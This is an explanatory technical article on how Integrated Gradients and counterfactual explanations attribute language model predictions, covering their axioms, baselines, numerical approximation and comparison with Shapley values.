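# Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations for language models: how they work, fail and compare

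## What does each method say about a model's prediction?

Integrated Gradients (IG) and counterfactual explanations both explain a single output of a language model. IG is an attribution method that scores each word of the input by its contribution to the output. A counterfactual explanation is a second text, as close to the original as possible, on which the model gives a different answer. To understand why a model marked a film review as negative, someone could colour the review's words by their IG scores, or look at a lightly edited review that the model marks as positive. Analysts apply both methods after training, without changing the model.

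### What the model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that is often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. The model computes its prediction by doing arithmetic on these lists.

A classifier computes a score for each possible label, usually converts the scores into probabilities, and predicts the label with the highest probability. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) illustrates this with sentences from film reviews. The model in the paper gives "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a 0.91 probability of being positive, and correctly labels it positive. It gives "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" a 0.18 probability of being negative, and so wrongly labels it positive. Much of the disagreement between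 attribution and counterfactuals depends on whether one wants to explain the probability, which varies by degree, or the label, which either changes or stays the same.

The models behind chatbots predict the next token. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Generating each token is therefore a classification with tens of thousands of possible labels, and the analyst has to choose which number to explain, typically the probability of one particular token. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, already did this for a translation system, where most of the score for the German "morgen" came from the English "morning". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports that researchers have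 recently adapted attribution methods to decoder-only models, which generate text token by token, and to outputs several tokens long.

IG also needs gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is how fast the output changes when that number moves slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model the slopes are the same everywhere, and practitioners have long multiplied each coefficient by its feature value to see what drove a prediction. In a deep network the slopes differ from place to place. The gradient at the review describes the model's sensitivity only at that point, and it can be zero for a word that matters a great deal because the function is flat there. IG avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a path that ends at the review.

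### A toy model

Two words are enough to show most of what the methods do. Take a model that classifies phrases such as "not good" and represents each phrase by two numbers. The number n stands for negation: it is −1 if "not" is present and +1 if it is absent. The number s stands for the sentiment word: 2 for "good", 0 for a neutral word, −2 for "bad". The score is

$$F = n \times s$$

and a score below zero means "negative". For "not good", n = −1 and s = 2, so F = −2 and the label is "negative", as it should be.

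A real model has far more coordinates per token than the toy model, and its function comes from training rather than from a person. Like a real model, though, the toy multiplies its inputs together, so the effect of "not" on the score depends on the word that follows it. This makes it hard for any method that must give each word its own number.

### A share of the score, or an edit that changes the answer

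Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information. For text, they mostly used all-zero embeddings. IG's attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. For "not good", IG must therefore split the phrase's score, minus the baseline's score, between "not" and "good". IG supports claims about how much a word contributed compared with no information.

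"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies IG's baseline by arguing that blaming a cause always involves a comparison with its absence, which it calls a counterfactual intuition. The usual contrast between attribution and counterfactuals is therefore slightly overstated, since IG also compares the text with something nobody wrote. The difference is that the analyst chooses IG's baseline beforehand, and it need not be a real text, whereas a counterfactual explanation requires finding a text that changes the model's answer.

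McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here x is the original text, f is the classifier, y′ is a label other than the one the model gave, and d measures how far apart two texts are, for instance by counting changed tokens. (Papers on IG also write x′ for the baseline.) Their example compares "I loved the movie", which the classifier labels positive, with "I hated the movie", which it labels negative. They conclude that the verb causes the output. That is reasonable, but the pair shows only that this one swap is enough to change the label, not what other swaps would do.

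Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use a softer version of the same problem. They minimise

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

and raise the weight λ until the output comes close enough to the target. One of their experiments shows how much rides on the distance d. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and then asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned students whose race, a variable that can only be 0 or 1, was 0.3, 0.9 or −0.4. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the grade average came out at −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Dividing each difference by the variable's spread in the data brought the grade averages back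 into a sensible range. Text makes the difficulty worse, if anything, because there is no word a fraction of the way from "good" to "bad".

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation without using a distance. It is a set of input features such that changing the whole set changes the decision, but changing only part of it does not. This is a weaker requirement than finding the smallest edit, since one text can have several such sets of different sizes.

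The same paper has the clearest small example of how a share of the score and a change of answer come apart. A system has three inputs, A₁, A₂ and A₃, all equal to 1. It computes

$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

and says yes if the result is at least 1. The result is 22, so the decision is yes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compute Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which one could add the features, and get 6, 6 and 10. A₃ has the largest weight. Yet setting A₃ to zero leaves a score of 2, and the decision stands. It stands even if A₁ goes as well. The only set that changes the decision is A₁ together with A₂. Their example does not use IG, but IG with an all-zero baseline gives the same 6, 6 and 10, because it too splits a product of two variables down the middle.

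The weights still correctly account for the 22, much of which does come from A₃. Fernández-Loría and colleagues say that importance weights were never meant to explain decisions. When people use the score as a number, for example to set insurance premiums, they want an explanation that adds up to the score.

Attributing the yes-or-no decision itself changes the Shapley values to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly gives A₃ no weight. But a second system, which outputs yes only if A₁ × A₂ is at least 1, gets the same weights. Removing either A₁ or A₂ changes the second system's decision, while both must be removed to change the first's, and this difference can't be seen from the weights alone. IG can't be used on the decision this way, because a yes-or-no decision is constant except where it jumps, so its gradients are zero.

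Counterfactuals can also miss features that a prediction depends on. In the law school experiment, the edits changed black students' race to white but left white students' race unchanged, even though the same network made all the predictions. Wachter and colleagues correctly conclude that if an edit changes race, the prediction for that person depends on race, but if it leaves race unchanged, the prediction may or may not depend on it. A single edit shows only one dependence, and it doesn't measure how much the unchanged words contributed to the score.

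Neither method describes the model's internal workings. Wachter and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a loan applicant does not need to know them and the bank may not want to disclose them. Sundararajan and colleagues say they did not address the model's internal workings or interactions between input features.

### Where the two ideas come from

The mathematics of IG comes from economics. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for splitting the cost of a shared project when that cost depends jointly on what each participant demands. IG is the same rule, with input features in place of participants and the model's output in place of the cost. In 2004 Eric Friedman proved that only methods that accumulate gradients along a path, as IG does, meet a certain list of conditions on how to share costs. Sundararajan and colleagues adopted this axiomatic approach because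 they could not think of an empirical test that would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from inputs that the testing itself had made unnatural. The axioms are meant to rule out bad attribution methods. But a fair way to split a cost is partly a convention, and people can agree on the split without agreeing on why the project cost so much.

Counterfactual explanations have roots in philosophy, particularly David Lewis's analysis of "if it had been otherwise" statements in terms of the closest possible world. In machine learning, they were first applied to text. In work from 2014, David Martens and Foster Provost looked for sets of words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling the page "adult". Wachter and colleagues gave the idea its general form and its name in a paper on European data protection law. In their standard example, a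 bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. They wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

The psychological case comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on how people explain things to each other. Its main finding is that people ask "why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unspoken. To explain why an image shows a spider rather than a beetle, one can say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings. Miller calls Q, the alternative outcome, the foil, and uses "counterfactual" for an alternative cause. In the optimisation problem above, y′ is the foil and x′ supplies the changed cause. A classifier with two labels has only one possible foil, but a next-token predictor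 has one for every other token in its vocabulary, so "why did it write this word?" has no single counterfactual answer until someone names the alternative.

Miller reports that Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber do not accept that all explanation works this way, since people who ask out of plain curiosity may have no foil in mind. The finding also concerns what people ask for and find natural, and does not show whether a particular explanation is true of a particular model.

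### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers keep those two matters apart with a pair of terms. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For methods that look only at inputs and outputs, "reasoning process" promises too much, and the workable reading is how accurately the explanation reflects what the output depends on. (Work on counterfactuals also uses "plausibility" for something else. McAleese and Keane mean by it that the edited text is realistic, the kind of input the model met in training.)

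If a model that decides on college applications relies heavily on the applicant's gender, an explanation that highlights grades and test scores would be false, but it would satisfy most readers. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) cites experiments on college admission, credit and reoffending in which unfaithful explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender in this way. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Readers who find an explanation plausible have little reason to look for a problem.

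An explanation can also look absurd and still be a useful, accurate description of the model. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the name "charles" turned up as a trigger for yes-or-no questions. The name has nothing to do with why "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" calls for a yes or a no, so anyone who judged explanations by how sensible they look would have rejected this one. But it was probably correct about the model, and the researchers took it as a sign that the model had picked up an accident of its training data.

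## How does Integrated Gradients compute a score for each word?

A function of one variable from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how a gradient can miss an input that matters:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. So f rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and then stays at 1. Between a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2, the output rises by 1, and only x could have caused the increase. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so an attribution based only on the gradient at the input gives x a score of 0.

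Researchers call this flattening "saturation", and it is common in real classifiers. Once a model gives a review a 0.999 probability of being negative, a small change to any one word hardly affects the probability.

Along the path from the baseline to the input, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an IG score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

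### Adding up slopes along a line

A text has many input numbers, and IG moves them all at once, in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The score of input number i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here α is the fraction of the way travelled from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope in direction i along that line, and the factor in front is how far number i moved. A number that is the same in the baseline and the input therefore scores zero, whatever the model does with it. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) explain a language model that rates texts for agency, meaning a focus on goals and achieving them. Their baseline keeps the special tokens that mark the start,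 end and padding of a text, so those tokens score zero.

Completeness takes only a few lines to derive. Write g(α) for the model's output at the point α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is a sum with one term for each input number:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating a slope gives back the total change, so

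$$F(x) - F(x') = g(1) - g(0) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

IG assigns each input number its own term of the sum. The scores add up for any baseline, so this is not evidence that the analyst chose the baseline well.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found and closed a gap in the 2017 paper's proof of completeness. Networks built from ReLUs have no gradient at points where the slope jumps. The 2017 paper assumed that the function only had to be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions but violates completeness, because it climbs from 0 to 1 while its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under two stronger conditions, that there is a limit on how steeply the function can change and that it has a gradient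 at almost every point of the path.

The condition on the path can fail. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a crease where x₁ = x₂, and the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along it. IG is undefined on that line because the function has no gradient there, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) also note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. With hundreds of numbers per token, a line is unlikely to follow a crease exactly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG on the network is the limit of IG on smoothed copies of the network when the line doesn't follow a crease.

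### From embedding numbers to words

IG scores every number in a token's embedding, so a single word may come with hundreds of scores. To get one score per token, add them up:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{token}} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_{k}$$

where d is the length of the embedding. The sum keeps its sign, so a reader can see whether the word pushed the output up or down, and the token scores still satisfy completeness. The same goes for words that the model splits into pieces. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, a software library for attribution on text-generating models, give the example of "Explanation", which becomes "Expl" and "anation". Adding the scores of the two pieces gives the word's score.

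*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) describes the mean and the L2 norm as two common alternatives to the sum. The mean is the sum divided by d, so it keeps the same sign and ranking when all tokens have embeddings of the same length. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, loses the signs of the scores. Suppose one word's embedding has two numbers with scores 0.6 and 0.8, and another's has two with scores 0.6 and −0.8. Both words have a norm of 1, but their sums are 1.4 and −0.2, so the first pushed the output up strongly and the second pulled it down a little.

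One argument for the norm is that large scores can cancel in a sum, but not in a sum of absolute values. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, where they trained image models to have stable attributions. For example, a word with scores of 3 and −3 gets a total of zero, although its embedding affected the output in both directions.

For text, though, the sum has another advantage. The axes of an embedding space are largely arbitrary. If someone rotated all the embeddings and adjusted the rest of the network to compensate, the model would compute the same thing. The summed IG scores would also stay the same, but the norms would generally change. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) lists both a signed and an absolute variant of IG, so "IG" may refer to different quantities in different papers.

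### The toy model, exactly and approximately

The toy model from the previous section scores a phrase as F = n × s, and "not good" is the point n = −1, s = 2. The baseline is (0, 0), where the score is 0. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to "not good", n = −α and s = 2α.

The slope of F in the direction of n is s. It averages 1 along the line, and n moves by −1, so "not" scores −1. The slope in the direction of s is n, which averages −½, and s moves by 2, so "good" also scores −1. The scores add up to −2, as completeness requires. (Another baseline can divide the same −2 differently.)

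IG marks "good" as negative because a stronger positive word next to "not" lowers this model's score further. The negative mark is not an error by the model or by IG.

Using only the gradient at "not good" would have given a worse answer. Multiplying each slope at that point by its input value gives −2 for "not" and −2 for "good". These add up to −4, twice the score being explained.

On a real model nobody can do the integral by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum over m equally spaced points:

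$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

This formula takes the slope at the right-hand end of each step. In the toy model with five steps, the points lie at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They average 0.6 instead of 0.5, so each word's average slope is a fifth too large. Each word gets −1.2 instead of −1, and the total is −2.4 instead of −2. With 20 steps each word gets −1.05, and with 300 about −1.003. Chen and colleagues write the sum with left-hand ends, which makes the scores too small in magnitude, at −0.8 per word with five steps.

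Taking the slope in the middle of each step, known as the midpoint rule, gives exactly −1 even with a single step. It is exact here because this model's slopes change at a constant rate along the line. On any smooth function, the midpoint rule's error shrinks faster than that of the endpoint rules as the number of steps grows, and it takes no extra computation.

How many steps does a real model need? Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference. For their translation system they used 100 to 1,000, because the network was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking the result against completeness: add up the scores, compare the total with F(x) − F(x′), and use more steps if the two don't match. Aghababaei and colleagues express the mismatch as a fraction of the true difference:

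$$\left|\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)}{F(x) - F(x')}\right|$$

In the toy model, this gap is 0.2 at five steps and 0.05 at 20. Sarti and colleagues chose their number of steps so that the gap was below 0.05. If that is an absolute gap in probability, 0.05 is small compared with a rise of 0.9 but is half of a rise of 0.1.

The check can also pass when the scores are wrong, because errors can cancel. For example, if F = x₁² − x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the true scores are 1 and −1. A right-hand sum with five steps gives 1.2 and −1.2. These add up to 0, which is exactly the difference in F between the input and the baseline, so completeness holds even though both scores are off by 20%. It is safer to also double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change.

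### What the axioms rule out

Integrating gradients along a curved path from baseline to input also satisfies completeness, so IG is not the only method with this property. Methods that integrate gradients along a path are called path methods, and IG is the one that uses a straight path. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on several further axioms to justify that choice.

Sensitivity requires that a feature get a nonzero score if the baseline and the input differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. Plain gradients can fail this requirement because of saturation. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two older methods that send a signal backwards through the network but block it at some ReLUs, can fail it too. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the output falls steadily as an input rises, yet both methods give that input a score of zero.

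The 2017 paper treated sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) adds that this holds only if a feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero. IG guarantees this, but a path on which the feature's value changes and then returns to the baseline does not, because the feature can receive a nonzero score.

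Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Consider these two:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks always agree, and at (3, 1) both output 1. With a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which replace gradients with finite differences at each layer, score the inputs differently in the two networks. The axiom is attractive because training can produce either version by chance. It also means that IG can't distinguish two models that reach the same answers in different ways.

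Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Some common adjustments to the computed scores violate this, such as taking absolute values or rescaling each text's scores to add up to 1.

The dummy axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity(b), requires a zero score for any input that the function does not depend on. Without it, a method could divide the change in output equally among all the words. This would satisfy completeness, linearity and implementation invariance, but the scores would be useless for identifying which words affected the output.

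Symmetry requires two inputs to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values and equal baselines. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with F = x₁x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area under the path within the unit square, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The straight line divides the square in half, so each input scores 1/2. A path that moves x₁ all the way first and then x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, only because x₂ moved last.

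The symmetry axiom rarely applies to language models. Word order matters to the model, so swapping two tokens usually changes the output, and two different words have different embeddings anyway. The axiom therefore supports the choice of a straight path mostly through cases that don't occur in real texts.

### Is IG the only method that qualifies?

Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims that don't hold as stated. The first is that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second is that IG is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. They acknowledged one exception, which is that averages over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms.

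Lerma and Lucas refuted the claim that symmetry makes IG unique. The symmetry axiom applies only when two inputs have equal baselines and equal final values, so they built a path that is straight in those cases and curved in all others. This path still satisfies the axiom. They call the example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

The claim about path methods fails because it rests on Eric Friedman's theorem from economics about sharing costs, whose assumptions don't hold for neural networks. Friedman assumed that the function never falls and that nobody's share is negative, which makes sense for costs because serving more demand never makes a project cheaper. But a network's output often falls when an input grows, and attributions have to be able to go below zero. Lundstrom and colleagues show that dropping Friedman's assumptions allows paths that double back on themselves.

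The function F = x₁x₂ shows how odd the results can be. Suppose the path starts at (0, 0), goes once round the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to the start, then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Adding up slopes along this path gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. The scores add up to 1, as they should, and dummy, linearity and implementation invariance all hold. But x₁ gets a negative score even though raising x₁ never lowers F anywhere in the square. No average over paths that always move towards the input could give x₁ a negative score here.

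Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are those that average over paths on which no feature moves back towards its baseline.

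More is needed to single out IG, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give several sets of conditions that do so. One set considers only methods that use a single path without doubling back, and requires symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that changing units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the scores. It forces the path to have the same shape, up to stretching, for every baseline and input, which rules out the bend that Lerma and Lucas used.

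IG is also the only method that satisfies another set of axioms, which doesn't assume a path. This set combines linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity with proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the baseline is zero, each input's score must be proportional to its value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more sense for investors sharing a return than for features of a model. For smooth functions, IG is also the only method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity roughly requires that if one input has a steeper slope than another throughout, it gets at least as large a score per unit of change from its baseline.

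These theorems are sound, but they show only that anyone who accepts a particular list of conditions has to use IG, not that IG is the right method for a given question. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and note that no cost-sharing method can have all the desirable properties at once.

### Where IG and Shapley values part

The Shapley value, an alternative to Integrated Gradients, satisfies most of the same axioms. It averages over different orders of switching the features, one at a time, from their baseline values to their input values. Each order traces a path along the edges of a box, so the Shapley value is an average over paths and passes the symmetry test. The single-path theorem above excludes it only because the theorem requires a single path. The main argument for that requirement is that a single path takes little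 computation.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the example F = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The straight line from baseline to input passes through points (α, 3α), where x₁ is smaller everywhere after the baseline. The output therefore equals x₁ along the whole line, so IG attributes the full change of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂.

The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over both orders of switching. If x₁ switches first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0, then rises to 1 when x₂ switches, so x₂ gets all the credit. If x₂ switches first, x₁ gets all the credit. Each input therefore gets an average of one half.

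Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results somewhat subjective, and mathematically it is. But the choice affects what a reader would predict. IG's score of zero might suggest that x₂ doesn't matter, although setting x₂ to 0 takes the output to 0. A reader who sees the Shapley score of one half might expect a slightly smaller x₂ to lower the output, but cutting x₂ from 3 to 2 changes nothing.

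IG and the Shapley value also differ when an input is raised to a power. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline and both inputs equal to 2. The Shapley value divides the output evenly, while IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101 because x₁ enters the product a hundred times. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find IG's division fairer. But the even division is just as good for somebody who wants to know what happens when an input goes to zero, because setting either input to zero makes the output zero.

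Words are either in a text or not, which seems to favour the Shapley comparison. But the time an exact calculation takes grows exponentially with the number of features, and a review of 20 words already has about a million possible subsets. Sampling a few orders is faster, but each order takes one model call per word. The Shapley comparison also feeds the model texts with arbitrary words missing, which Sundararajan and colleagues suspected would distort the scores. IG has a similar problem, because the points along its line are not texts.

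### What changes when the model generates text

For each token in its vocabulary, a generative model computes a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities y:

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

IG can explain either the logit or the probability of the token that the model produced. The choice matters because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose that the word "however" in a prompt adds 5 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. This shift has no effect on what the model writes or on the IG scores for a token's probability. But by linearity, it adds 5 to the score that "however" gets when IG explains any token's logit.

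Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, conclude from this that IG should use probabilities. They add that a classifier is trained through its probabilities, so training does not constrain the part that all the logits share. Their companion paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), demonstrates the problem. They altered an image classifier so that activity in the top left corner of its last pooling layer raised all the logits together. Its predictions stayed exactly the same. Heatmaps computed from the logits now highlighted that corner, whether the target was a soccer ball or a maze, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, another gradient-based method, but the calculation with "however" shows that IG has the same weakness.

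This was a deliberate alteration, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces large common shifts. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also reports that, on image models, methods that integrate gradients did better when they explained logits. Madsen and colleagues present IG for text with the logit as the output, so the practice is not unusual.

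The logarithm of the probability may be the best compromise for generated text. Like the difference between two tokens' logits, it doesn't change when the same amount is added to every token's logit. It also stays informative when the probability is tiny, as it often is near the baseline for one token among tens of thousands. Lerma and Lucas suggest trying it, although in their preliminary tests on images, which did not include IG, it mostly produced similar pictures to the probability. In generation, the log-probabilities of successive tokens also add up to the log-probability of the whole reply, so if the reply is held fixed, the prompt's IG scores for the individual tokens add up to its scores for the reply.

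For a classifier, IG produces one row of scores, with one score per input token. For generated text, it produces a table of scores for how much each input token contributed to each output token. The table grows as the model generates text, because the tokens it has already generated also serve as inputs and are scored too.

Scoring only the input words, and not the words the model has already generated, can hide the explanation. Sarti and colleagues had a model translate "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch, and it wrote "zijn baan", "his job". They scored the words with gradient times input rather than IG. For the wrong pronoun, the English word "teacher" scored only 0.03, while "leraar", the Dutch word for a male teacher that the model had already written, scored 0.13. The model probably settled on a man when it translated "teacher" and then kept the pronoun consistent, which scores for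 the English words alone would not have suggested.

The same paper also ran IG itself on a translation model. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for he, she and it, so a translator into English has to choose one. Sarti and colleagues put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir ...", meaning "he or she is a ...", and the model wrote "she" for only five of them. They then measured how strongly each method tied the English pronoun to the occupation, and whether that link was stronger for occupations with a lopsided gender balance in American labour statistics. The rank correlation was 0.25 for plain gradients and 0.22 for gradient times input, both statistically significant. The correlation for IG was 0.09, which was not significant. This is weak evidence against IG, since nobody knows how much the model relied on the occupation in each sentence. The scores were L2 norms, so they could not show whether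 an occupation pushed the model towards "he" or "she".

Integrated Gradients needs a separate integral for each generated token, and each step of an integral needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. At 300 steps, explaining one classification takes 300 pairs of passes, and explaining a 200-token reply takes 60,000. This computing time is a good reason to explain only the few tokens of interest.

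## Which baseline and path suit text?

IG scores are relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what they mean. Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline for which the model's output is near zero. The scores then add up to roughly the model's output for the actual input, which makes them easier to interpret.

That advice leaves a lot of choice. In the toy model, where F = n × s, the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) both have a score of 0. The first gives "not" and "good" attributions of −1 each. The second represents a neutral word without "not", which somebody could write. On the line from (1, 0) to "not good", n falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0, while s rises from 0 to 2 and averages 1. "Not" therefore gets an attribution of −2 × 1 = −2, and "good" gets 2 × 0 = 0.

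The model's score is 0 at every baseline of the form (a, 0). With such a baseline, "not" gets an attribution of −(1 + a) and "good" gets a − 1. These always add up to −2, but any split is possible, depending on a. With a = −1, "not" gets 0 and "good" gets −2, while with a = 3, "not" gets −4 and "good" gets +2.

With a = −1, "not" scores 0 because n is −1 in both the baseline and the text, and a number that is the same in both always scores 0. If the baseline is the phrase "good", (1, 2), then "good" scores 0 for the same reason and "not" scores −4. These scores are a sensible measure of what adding "not" did to "good", but the 0 doesn't mean that the model ignores "good".

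The neutral output also depends on which output the analyst explains. An undecided two-label classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5. If it gives a baseline a probability near 0 of being positive, it is confidently labeling that baseline negative. But when the output is the probability of a particular next token, that probability is near 0 for almost any baseline.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, found a similar mismatch in image models. An object detector given a black image still outputs boxes and class scores. They conclude that the analyst should choose the baseline by looking at the input and accept whatever the model outputs for it. For images they recommend all zeros, because a pixel value of zero means no light. The numbers in an embedding have no such natural zero.

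### What does it mean for a word to be absent?

| Baseline | What "absent" means | Does the model meet it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | The origin of the embedding space | Normally not |
| Padding token | Filler that brings short texts up to a common length | Often, but models usually ignore it |
| Mask token | A word is here, but hidden | Yes, if the model learned by filling in masks |
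| Unknown token | A word is here, but it isn't in the vocabulary | Sometimes, if the vocabulary has such a token |
| Average embedding | A blend of all the tokens | No |
| Sampled texts | Some other word is here | Yes, if they come from the training data |

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the **zero vector** by arguing that unimportant words tend to end up with short embeddings during training, so in the limit the zero vector represents unimportance. They acknowledged that it is not a valid input to a text model. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the IG scores for a question-answering example and suggested that the zero baseline might be the cause.

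The position of zero is also arbitrary. If someone added the same vector to every embedding and had the first layer subtract it again, the model would treat every text exactly as before, but the zero vector would mean something else. In the toy model, negation could equally be represented by a number z that is 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, with F = (1 − 2z) × s. The model's outputs stay the same, but the zero baseline now means "no negation, neutral word", and the scores change from −1 and −1 to −2 and 0. A mask, a padding token or an average embedding would have shifted with the other embeddings.

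Researchers disagree about why the padding token is a poor baseline. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that its embedding is untrained, so it could by chance lie close to some words and far from others. Words close to the baseline tend to get small scores because the path to them is short. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) suggests instead that training may have changed the padding embedding. The correct explanation depends on the model, but the embedding doesn't mean "no information" in either case.

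Both papers prefer the **mask token**. BERT, RoBERTa and similar models are trained to predict masked words, so their mask embedding has stood in for words of every kind. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* also measured the model's output for texts made up only of masks or only of padding. At a maximum length of 50 tokens, the output was 0.08 for masks and 0.69 for padding, but at a length of one token it was 1.36 and 1.40, so neither is near zero for very short texts. The argument from training is better than the one from near-zero output, because several baselines in the toy model score exactly 0 but give the words different attributions.

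Even so, BERT's training hides only about 15% of the tokens in a text, so a text made up entirely of mask tokens is unlike the texts the model was trained on. Fine-tuning a BERT classifier also usually involves no mask tokens. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* addresses this by masking tokens during fine-tuning.

Next-token models have no trained mask token to use as a baseline, and a padding baseline is hard to interpret. In the Qwen models, for example, the same token serves as padding and marks the end of a text, so a baseline meant to represent missing words may instead signal that the document has ended.

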